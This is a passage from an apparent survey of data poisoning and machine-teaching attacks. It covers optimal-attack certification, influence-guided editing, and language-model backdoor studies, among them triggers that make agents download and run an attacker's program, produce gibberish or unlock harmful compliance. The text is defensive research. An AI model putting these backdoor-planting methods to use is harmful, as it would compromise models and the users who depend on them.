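1. *The data.* Each training example i has a variable sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. The sum of the sᵢ can be at most n. Other variables hold the changed features and label.
2. *The training.* Equations describe each prediction, its loss, the gradient and the resulting update. Many of them multiply two unknowns, because both the data and the weights can vary.
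3. *The test.* A binary variable for each test example records the trained model's prediction, and the program maximises the number of errors. Other objectives are possible, such as the total training loss.

Neural networks also need an encoding of the ReLU function, z = max(0, u). If u must lie between L and U, with L negative and U positive, the program uses a binary variable a and four inequalities:

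$$z\ge u,\qquad z\ge 0,\qquad z\le u-L(1-a),\qquad z\le Ua$$

When a = 1, the constraints force z to equal u and u to be at least zero. When a = 0, they force z to be zero and u to be zero or less.

The framework covers two threat models. In the first, the attacker can change up to n examples, within limits on how far each feature and label may move. This model includes pure label flipping and clean-label attacks. In the second, the attacker can replace up to n examples with any points from a bounded region. In both, the attacker knows the initial weights and the order of the data, which are fixed.

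As in Costa and colleagues' work, an attack is optimal if it reaches a proven upper limit on the damage. Here a single computation gives both the attack and the limit. Every solution the solver finds is a real attack, and relaxing some of the constraints gives the limit. Suppose the solver has found an attack that causes seven errors on 40 test examples, and has shown that no attack can cause more than nine. The model will then get at least 31 right under any permitted attack. If further computation lowers the limit to seven, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact, because no permitted change to the data can cause an eighth error. If time runs out first, the nine-error certificate remains valid.

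So far, the method has handled only very small problems. The formulation covers networks with several layers, but every experiment trained a single linear layer, with a limit of one hour per problem. One experiment used 80 examples from the Iris flower dataset, with four features each, and trained for 16 updates (four passes through the data in batches of 20). In another, with 100 examples and nine features, the solver proved optimality only for attacks with fewer than six flipped labels. The number of possible attacks grows quickly with the number of flips, from about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 to about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

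Hidden layers would make the problem much larger, because each ReLU unit needs a binary variable for every example at every step. A network with 100 hidden units, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 20, would need two million binary variables.

Solving small problems exactly can still show what an optimal attack looks like. In a linear regression on 320 diabetes patients, the attacker could shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 and wanted to maximise the loss throughout training. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

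### Choosing which training examples to edit

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Researchers developed it to explain models, but an attacker can use it to choose which examples to edit. Most attacks on language-model pretraining insert explicit examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Rosser and colleagues instead use influence functions to find the most influential existing examples, then make small changes to them.

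They tested this on CIFAR-10 by editing 100 of 45,000 training images and repeating the last of ten rounds of training. In 2,000 trials, the probability of the target label always rose, and the model chose that label in 37% of trials, up from 10%. The starting share was 10% because they paired each of 200 images with all ten labels, including the one the model already gave it. If those 200 trials kept their labels, the attack succeeded in about 30% of the other 1,800. The effect shrank when they retrained the model for longer.

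The same method barely worked on a language model with eight million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 stories, changing about 19 tokens (words or parts of words) in each, to make the model predict one animal's name in place of another's. The probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. In another experiment, with small models trained on ciphers, the attack mostly amplified tendencies the models already had.

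Larger edits to training examples have larger effects. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four language models with one to seven billion parameters. Rewriting the responses in these examples reliably made the models either more or less likely to say that a question had no answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

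They also tried to make OLMo2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, refuse harmful requests less often. The table shows its scores on four safety tests, where higher is safer.

| Change to the training data | HarmBench | WildGuard | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.792 | 0.693 |
| Delete examples chosen by influence | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.784 | 0.667 |
| Rewrite the same examples | 0.416 | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.567 |
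| Rewrite random examples | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.346 | 0.520 |

Most of the damage comes from rewriting the responses. Choosing examples by influence made the attack considerably more effective on HarmBench and WildGuard but made almost no difference on WildJailbreak, and random examples did more damage on DAN. The rewritten responses also show the unwanted behaviour openly, so they would be easier to notice than small edits.

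Deleting training examples often fails even with other ways of choosing them. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that appeared when they fine-tuned a version of OLMo-3 7B on 25,000 examples. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible. This was generally no better than removing random examples, except for refusal. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not make the model use less bold text. Their best guess is that most of these behaviours were already in the model and fine-tuning only brought them out. If so, an attacker who controls only the fine-tuning data can't remove them by deletion.

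Poor attribution can also be the cause. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, and removing 6,000 chosen by influence lowered it to 12.2%. When a language model chose the examples by reading each one, it found 97% of the risky ones, and removing its choices lowered the rate to zero. *Delta-Influence* also reports that standard influence estimates often fail to trace abnormal behaviour to the poisoned examples that caused it.

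### Which attacks are provably optimal?

Existing proofs of optimality depend on convexity, a formula for the learned model, or a search small enough to finish. They cover least squares with altered labels, Ma and colleagues' attack on logged rewards, and the linear models in the mixed-integer experiments. *Exact Certification* also describes earlier certificates for label poisoning of graph neural networks, but these certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

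The attacks on ordinary neural networks are only the strongest found so far. Gradient Canceling beat TGDA, and under pixel limits the metagradient attack beat Gradient Canceling, so neither earlier attack was optimal in those tests. Nobody has shown that the metagradient attack is optimal. That would require proving an upper limit on the damage any attack could do, and the limit would have to be close to the damage this attack does. Existing methods that scale to larger networks can give very loose limits. On the small linear models in the mixed-integer experiments, these methods could not rule out an attack that reduced test accuracy to zero.

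## Does a larger language model need more poisoned examples?

At least one simple backdoor appears to need no more poisoned examples in a larger language model than in a smaller one. Language models first learn from a huge body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attack that must poison a fixed share of it requires more poisoned documents as models grow. If the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, the extra text gives no protection, and attackers have more places to plant them.

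Earlier work mostly assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and needed at most 250 poisoned documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

### The same 250 documents at every size

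Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, to vary the data at a fixed model size. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

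The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. This behaviour was chosen partly because its success can be measured during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to study at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will give such answers even without the trigger.

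The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish has high perplexity. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase was above 200 for every model with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore does not require a fixed share of the training data. If it did, the largest model would have needed more than 2,000 poisoned documents, because 100 were too few for the smallest.

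The experiment doesn't show that the number of poisoned documents needed is exactly constant, because it tested only three numbers. If the requirement had risen from 110 documents to 240 as models grew, the final results would have looked the same. Results during training suggest less variation than that, since models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

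### Mixing, order and fine-tuning

A second set of experiments used a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, but they did not test this.

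They also resumed training from three checkpoints, one early, one halfway and one near the end, with the same learning rate. Four fully poisoned batches were enough at all three, although the last checkpoint had already been trained on four times as much clean data as the first.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, gave a similar picture. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned ones. The formula they fitted to these results is

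$$\text{success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

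The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered, and the attack worked best when the poisoned ones were spread throughout fine-tuning. When they all came first, enough clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. When they all came last, the attack on Llama worked with about 100 poisoned examples but failed with 20, and it also failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks on data streams depended on the step size in the same way.

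### Do harder behaviours need more?

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, for example. Souly and colleagues leave open both that question and whether such backdoors would survive realistic later training. In their own small test, training Pythia afterwards to answer German questions in English brought the German backdoor's success rate close to zero, and with GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%.

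In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour and a full course of later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts ran the attack when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

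| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. It does isolate the effect of model size, and larger models were more vulnerable. This fits a suggestion by Souly and colleagues that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the dilution of poisoned examples by extra clean data.

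The harder backdoor was much weaker when Hu and colleagues used less poison. In single runs with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0% at the full poisoning rate to 0.8% at a tenth of it and 1.4% at a two-hundredth. The smallest amount was 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, roughly as much text as the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiment. So a small, fixed amount of text can occasionally produce a complex behaviour, but nobody has shown that it can do so reliably.

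An attack without a trigger may follow a different rule. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They increased the amount of data with model size but kept the poisoned share fixed, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poisoned data as the smallest. Before fine-tuning, the preference was about equally strong at every size, as one would expect if the share mattered. If only the count mattered, larger models should have shown a stronger preference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they did not also test a fixed count. Clean fine-tuning then weakened the preference more in larger models, the opposite of what one might guess from the agent experiment.

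Graf and colleagues also estimated that only about 0.13% of attempts to get a poisoned web comment into a training set would succeed, because most pages take no comments and filters discard many of the rest. An attacker would therefore need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the data.

### General damage and the number two

A poisoned model may also get worse at ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison resembled that of Souly and colleagues, with a trigger followed by gibberish or by French, but they tested the models on clean text without the trigger. If Δ is the relative increase in perplexity over a matching clean model, they found approximately

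$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here ε is the poisoned share of all training tokens, which is almost the same as the poisoning ratio when little of the data is poisoned. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

This is surprising because a smooth learner should have an exponent of 2. For example, if a learner averages its training numbers, the clean numbers average 0, and a share ε of the data are poisoned 1s, the learner returns ε instead of 0. With the loss ½(θ − x)², its average loss on clean data rises by ε²/2, so doubling the poisoned share quadruples the damage.

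Halder and colleagues prove this for a broad class of learners. Let θ₀ be the clean optimum, H the curvature of the clean training loss there, G the curvature of the loss on clean test data, and g the average gradient of the poison. Then, for small ε,

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,\qquad \Delta\approx\frac{\varepsilon^{2}}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$$

The first equation means that the parameters move in proportion to ε. The clean test loss has zero slope at its minimum, so for small moves the damage grows with the square of the move. The proof requires the losses to be analytic, meaning that a power series, which has only whole-number powers, describes them near θ₀. It also requires that θ₀ minimise both the training loss and the test loss, and that both losses curve upward in every direction there.

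### How heavy tails change the exponent

A fractional exponent is possible only if at least one of these conditions fails. Halder and colleagues propose a combination of heavy-tailed data, where rare examples have very large values, and truncation, which cuts off any value above a limit τ.

Suppose the chance that a clean value exceeds u is u^(−q). Truncation throws away real information in the largest values, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−(q−1)). Raising the limit reduces this error but gives the poison more influence, because a poisoned value can now be as large as the higher limit. That error is proportional to ετ. The best limit balances the two:

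$$\tau\propto\varepsilon^{-1/q},\qquad \text{damage}\propto\big(\tau^{-(q-1)}+\varepsilon\tau\big)^2\propto\varepsilon^{\,2-2/q}$$

Ignoring constants, the best limit for q = 2 and ε = 1% is 10. Both errors are then 0.1, so the damage is 0.2² = 0.04. For ε = 0.01%, the best limit is 100 and the damage is 0.0004. Reducing the poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by the same factor, so the exponent is 1. Under the smooth law, the damage would fall by a factor of 10,000.

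This calculation assumes plenty of clean data for every parameter. Halder and colleagues also solve a regression model in which each example carries information about only one parameter. If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed as the model grows, each parameter gets only a few, and a single poisoned example can change it a lot. The exponent is then q/(q + 2), or ½ for q = 2, so a hundredth of the poison would still do a tenth of the damage. Simulations matched both exponents for values of q between 1.5 and 4.

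These proofs cover the regression model. For real pretraining, Halder and colleagues offer only a hypothesis, in which the length of training replaces the limit τ. Training quickly converges along directions in parameter space where the loss curves steeply, but makes little progress along nearly flat ones before it stops. If very flat directions are common enough, stopping acts like truncating a heavy-tailed quantity. Measurements on one 168-million-parameter model support the heavy tail, although part of the measured range was numerically unreliable.

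The balancing is a weaker part of the argument. The regression model uses the best limit for each amount of poison, but nobody chooses the length of a pretraining run that way, so Halder and colleagues have to assume that the length happens to be of the right order. Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. A model that stops before its optimum can suffer damage proportional to ε as well as ε², and over a short range the sum of the two can look like a power between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues include such a linear term but argue that it can't explain the exponents of their larger models.

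### Count or share? An argument by analogy

The same poisoned documents can cause both the backdoor and the general damage, so the difference must come from what the researchers measured. An analogy with linear learners may explain the difference, but nobody has proved that explanation for language models.

In the earlier inequality for logistic regression, the attacker must offset the total gradient of the clean data at the target model. Every clean example adds to what the attacker must offset if the target behaves differently from a cleanly trained model on inputs that the clean data contain, but there is little to offset if it behaves differently only on inputs that the clean data never contain.

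For example, suppose a logistic regression model has two features, x and a trigger feature t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. All clean examples have x = 1, t = 0 and a positive label. The model has no bias term, the penalty is ½‖θ‖², and features can't exceed 1 in size. One attacker wants the model to call ordinary inputs negative, and another wants this only when the trigger is present. The second attacker adds copies of x = 1, t = 1, labelled negative, and succeeds once n(1 + e^(n/2)) > N, where n is the number of copies and N is the number of clean examples.

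| Clean examples | Poison needed to change ordinary inputs | Copies that change triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 22 |

The first attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, while the second needs a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples. That number rises slightly as clean data are added, because the model becomes more confident about x = 1 and the trigger has to overcome that confidence.

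A rare trigger phrase is like the feature t, since pretraining data almost never contain it. General text quality is like the first attacker's problem, because the model learns it from all the clean text. A preference between Boeing and Airbus is also like the first attacker's problem if the clean data contain a lot of text about both. In the regression model of Halder and colleagues, too, one poisoned example has the most effect on parameters that few clean examples inform.

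The analogy is weakest where networks share parameters between inputs. In the linear example, clean data without the trigger do not directly change the trigger's weight, but in Pythia, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. A network also has to learn to recognise the trigger and produce the behaviour, whereas the linear learner starts with a feature for the trigger and only has to predict a single label. A complex behaviour may therefore take many more poisoned examples. As with other sequential learners, the learning rate and the order of the data can also change the number needed.

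None of these attacks is known to use the fewest poisoned examples possible. Souly and colleagues did not optimise their documents, so the best attack would need at most 250 to produce that behaviour in those models. The design of the poison can also matter. In their agent experiment, Hu and colleagues compared sample conversations that demonstrate the behaviour with ordinary prose that states the rule. With the file-path trigger and poison making up 0.1% of tokens in both cases, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 3.2% with the conversations and 92.7% with the prose.

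## What if the attacker does not know the learning algorithm?

An attacker who does not know the learning algorithm can often still do damage, but usually can't produce an exact target model. The attacks described so far mostly assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and often the clean data, and few real attackers know that much.

Assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm gives a worst case. It also follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses fully informed attacks to estimate the worst damage a system could suffer.

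But a defender cannot use a worst case to estimate how much damage to expect. If a fully informed attacker needs 10 examples, one who has to guess the settings might need 12 or 10,000.

### A wrong guess about the penalty

In the earlier ridge regression example, the learner returns xy/(x² + λ). A teacher who assumes λ = 1 would use (1, 2) to teach θ* = 1, but a learner with λ = 2 would return 2/3. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner aware of this mistake could correct it by replacing (1, 2) with (1, 3), but the victim of an attack has no reason to do so.

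The teacher can reduce the error by using a larger input, so that the data outweigh the penalty. The example (10, 10.1) also teaches θ* = 1 when λ = 1, and it gives 101/102, or about 0.99, when λ = 2.

No finite training set is exactly right for both penalties. If the rows of X are the inputs and Y lists the labels, ridge regression returns θ* only when

$$(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)\,\theta^{*}=X^{\top}Y$$

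If the same data also worked for another penalty λ′, subtracting the two equations would give (λ − λ′)θ* = 0, so either the penalties would be equal or the target would be zero.

The same argument applies to any smooth loss, because the training examples fix the gradient of the loss at θ*, and this can balance the gradient of the penalty for only one value of λ. The argument fails for the hinge loss, which has a corner at a score of 1. For example, three copies of (0.12, 0.16), labelled positive, teach an SVM without a bias term the earlier target (3, 4) for every positive λ up to 0.12. Each copy has a score of exactly 1, where the subgradient of the hinge loss with respect to the score can have any magnitude from zero to one, so the loss can balance the penalty for any λ in that range. For this learner, the attacker needs to know only an upper limit on λ.

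When the training set already contains clean data, a wrong guess about the data can matter more than a wrong guess about the penalty. In the earlier least-squares attack, one example at x = 1 with the label −2,001 outweighed 1,000 clean examples and gave a slope of −1. Adding a penalty of 1 would change the slope to −0.999, while having 1,100 clean examples instead of 1,000 would change it to −0.82.

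### Probing the learner

A teacher who knows the type of learner but not its settings may be able to work them out by asking for predictions. Zhu and colleagues call such a learner a greybox student. In the ridge example, the teacher shows (1, 2) and asks for a prediction at x = 1. From the answer, 2/3, the teacher can work out that λ = 2, and a second copy of (1, 2) then brings the learner to 4/(2 + 2) = 1. If the answer could be off by up to 0.1, the teacher can only narrow λ to between about 1.6 and 2.5 and has to ask more questions.

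*Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a sequential learner whose current model the teacher can't fully observe. The teacher gives the learner "exams" to estimate its state, and provably teaches it faster than it would learn without a teacher.

### One training set for many learners

If probing is impossible, the teacher can look for data that work reasonably well on every plausible learner. Zhu and colleagues describe two versions of this problem:

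$$\min_D\ \max_{\lambda}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta_\lambda)+\eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D)$$

$$\min_D\ \int f(\lambda)\,\text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta_\lambda)\,d\lambda+\eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D)$$

θ̂_λ is the model that the learner with penalty λ learns from D. The first version minimises the risk for the worst learner. The second minimises the average risk, weighted by the teacher's beliefs f(λ) about which learners are likely.

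Suppose the penalty is either 1 or 2 and the teacher may show one example at x = 1. A label of 2.4 minimizes the worst-case error, giving slopes of 1.2 and 0.8. If both penalties are equally likely, a label of about 2.31 minimizes the average squared error. If the teacher thinks a penalty of 1 is nine times as likely as a penalty of 2, the label that minimizes the average falls to about 2.05, while the worst-case label is still 2.4.

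More examples reduce the worst-case error. Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, calculate how many a teacher needs when inputs must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty could be anywhere from λ_L to λ_U. To bring every learner within r of a target larger than r in size, the minimum is

$$n=\left\lceil\max\left\{\frac{(\lambda_U-\lambda_L)\,|\theta^{*}|}{2r}-\frac{\lambda_L+\lambda_U}{2},\ 1\right\}\right\rceil$$

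For penalties between 1 and 2 and θ* = 1, four examples bring every learner within 0.1 of the target, but getting within 0.01 takes 49. For penalties between 0.1 and 10, getting within 0.1 takes 45 copies of (1, 1.101). The number of examples needed depends on the range of penalties, not on how many learners there are.

In the last case, a teacher who can divide the learners into 12 groups by penalty needs only 12 examples, one per group. Someone who poisons a public dataset usually can't do this, because everyone downloads the same data.

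*Iterative Classroom Teaching* studies sequential learners that start from different models and have different learning rates. It proves that the number of examples grows with the number of learners or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller, and only logarithmically with the required accuracy. This bound assumes the teacher fully knows how the learners update, but the teaching strategy also tolerates some error in that knowledge.

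### Searching with outcomes alone

An attacker who can train the victim's model, or a copy of it, doesn't need to know how it learns. The attacker can try a training set, measure the result and try another. This search is hard because there are many possible training sets, about 10²¹ for nine examples chosen from a pool of 900, and testing each one takes a full training run.

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, make this search practical for backdoors in language models. They fine-tune the model on a few hundred random sets of poisoned examples and train a small text model to predict each set's success from its wording. The small model then scores 500,000 new sets. They test ten of these, mostly the highest-scoring. Then they add the results to the small model's training data and repeat the process.

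They tested three backdoors on Llama-3-8B, which made the model refuse harmless requests, answer them with a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on new inputs. All the methods used 1,500 training runs and the same number of poisoned examples.

| How the poisoned examples were chosen | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
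| At random, average result | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| At random, best set found | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| By influence estimates | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| By learned search | 72% | 92% | 67% |

The influence estimates used the model's gradients, which were not available to the learned search. Their main weakness is that they score examples one at a time, while success depends on the combination of examples. For the refusal backdoor, four copies of the best single example never worked.

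The search also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Muhamed and colleagues could fine-tune only through an online service. In 200 training runs, the search found a pair of poisoned examples that succeeded 72% of the time. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best of them reached 46%. A defender who tests only random poison could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

This attacker still needs the victim's base model and clean data, because each training run in the search uses them. The attacker does not need to know the model's internals, but must be able to test the attack before carrying it out.

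### Teaching a black-box learner

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) assumes even less about the learner. The teacher doesn't know which hypotheses the learner considers. It knows only that there are at most N of them, that the target is one of them, and that the learner always chooses one that fits every example it has seen.

A teacher who doesn't know the learning algorithm and gets no feedback may have to show every item. Suppose the items are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), all labelled positive, and the same three with minus signs, labelled negative. The learner uses a threshold on one feature, but the teacher doesn't know which. If the learner uses the first feature, (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3) are enough. But if the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), that learner could put its threshold at 1.5 and get the item wrong. Leaving out any other item allows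 a similar mistake on one of the features, so the teacher has to show all six.

A teacher who can test the learner after each round needs far fewer examples in many cases. The algorithm gives each of the m items a weight of 1/m and a random threshold. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find every item that the learner's current model gets wrong, and stop if there are none.
2. Double the weights of those items until they add up to at least 1.
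3. Show the learner each item whose weight has passed its threshold for the first time.

If the smallest teaching set has t examples, at least one of them must expose each wrong model. Every doubling therefore doubles the weight of one of those t items. No weight can exceed 2, so there are at most t log₂(2m) doublings. From this, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the expected number of examples is at most

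$$\big(1+t\log_2(2m)\big)\big(\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For thresholds on a list of a million numbers, a fully informed teacher needs two examples. With a 1% chance of failure, the bound for the black-box teacher is about 790.

This requires a large number of tests, since in the worst case the teacher has to check every item. In an experiment with 4,000 points, the algorithm found 19 that trained an SVM to within 0.01 of the accuracy it reached on the full set. For 60,000 handwritten digits, the algorithm needed 4,445 of them.

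*Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to targets the learner can't represent exactly, where the goal is the best available approximation. It also proves better bounds for learners that choose at random among the hypotheses that fit the examples, or that prefer one close to their current model.

Neither result carries over directly to poisoning. Clean data usually contradict the poison, so the victim can't fit every example.

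### Does poison made for one model work on another?

An attacker who can't test the victim at all can train a substitute, called a surrogate, on similar data, design the poison for it and hope that the poison transfers. Demontis and colleagues analyse when this works. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss on clean validation data with respect to a poisoned example, and ĝ the same gradient for the surrogate. If the attacker may move the example a distance ε, the victim's loss rises by approximately

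$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between g and ĝ. A fully informed attacker has φ = 0. At 60 degrees, the attack does half as much damage. The size of g depends only on the victim, so some victims are vulnerable whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss changes when it trains on a different sample, because an attack fitted to the quirks of one sample may not transfer.

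Demontis and colleagues tested linear and nonlinear classifiers on 500 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, with poison making up to 20% of the training set. The best surrogates were generally regularised about as strongly as the victim, because their gradients then pointed in similar directions. Poison made for strongly regularised linear models had little effect on neural networks. In some cases, though, poison made for a surrogate did more damage than poison optimised for the victim. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates, which can lead gradient ascent to a better local optimum. The attack with full knowledge of the victim was therefore not always the most damaging in those tests, although it would have been if the optimisation had found the best possible poison.

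Recent backdoor and hijacking attacks transfer well:

- *Image classifiers.* *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) varied the surrogate's architecture and optimiser on CIFAR-10. The success rate changed by at most 3.28 percentage points, and by less than one point in 18 of 25 settings.
- *Model hijacking.* The attack in *Osmosis Distillation* (2026) makes a model learn a hidden task alongside its own. Poison made with a ResNet-18 succeeded 98.81% of the time on the same architecture and 97.90% on DenseNet-121.
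- *Text classifiers.* *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found that poison transferred well among three transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It generally transferred less well to them from an LSTM, an older design.
- *Language models.* Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report an attack that works regardless of which model generated the poisoned data and which model trains on them.

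This is likely because these attackers don't need the learner to end up with exact parameters. In the ridge example, training on (1, 2) gives the wrong slope if the penalty λ isn't 1, but the slope is positive for every penalty. An attacker who only wants positive inputs to get positive predictions therefore doesn't need to know λ. Similarly, most learners that can detect a trigger can learn to associate it with a label.

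The benefit of optimising the poison transfers less reliably. Muhamed and colleagues tested the sets they had selected for Llama-3-8B on nine other models. The best of ten selected sets beat the best of ten random ones on six models for refusal and six for harmful compliance, but on only four for the destructive command.

Even on the original model, the selected sets could fail when the training conditions changed. Doubling the clean data reduced their success to zero when every training step used the whole dataset, but success on the same data reached 71% in some runs when each step used a small batch. Souly and colleagues had found that extra clean data made little difference to their backdoors. But Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used close to the fewest poisoned examples that worked, so their attacks had little margin for error.

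## Why are some learners and datasets easier to steer than others?

The same share of poisoned training data can raise one model's error far more than another's. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran the strongest known attacks on linear support vector machines, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rose by more than 30 percentage points on the Enron spam data but by less than 4 on handwritten 6s and 9s. The learner was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the data. In other cases it comes from the learner, or from how many examples the task takes to learn.

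### What does regularisation buy?

A stronger penalty increases the number of examples needed to teach a target model, which grows with λ‖θ*‖². But a stronger penalty doesn't always protect the model's predictions from poisoning. Suppose ridge regression fits a line through the origin to ten clean examples of y = x, all with x equal to 1 or −1. Adding one poisoned example at x = 1 with the label −10 makes the slope exactly zero for every λ, because the penalty shrinks the influence of the clean data and the poison by the same factor.

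The penalty helps when the poison lies in a direction that the clean data barely cover. Suppose 1,000 clean examples all have features (1, 0) and the label 1, and the attacker adds one example with features (0, 1) and the label 1. Without a penalty, both weights are 1. With λ = 10, the second weight is only 0.09, while the first is still 0.99. With λ = 1,000, the second weight is close to 0, but the first falls to 0.5, so the model fits the clean data badly.

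The best λ therefore depends on the attack, yet earlier analyses kept it fixed. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that this exaggerates the danger, because a victim who tunes λ on poisoned data may choose a different value. They give the victim a small trusted set of clean examples, D_val, and let both sides optimise the loss on it:

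$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D}\ L(D_{\text{val}};\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta=A_\lambda(D)$$

D is the poisoned training set, and A_λ is the learner with penalty λ. The experiments used logistic regression on three pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 0s and 8s. The attacker could replace up to 35% of the 5,000 training images, and the trusted set had 500 or 1,000 images.

The error rose steeply as the poison increased when there was no penalty, or when λ was set to the value that worked best on clean data. A very large fixed λ kept the rise moderate but made the model less accurate when there was no attack. Tuning λ on the trusted images gave about the same accuracy on clean data as no penalty, and did about as well as the large λ under heavy poisoning.

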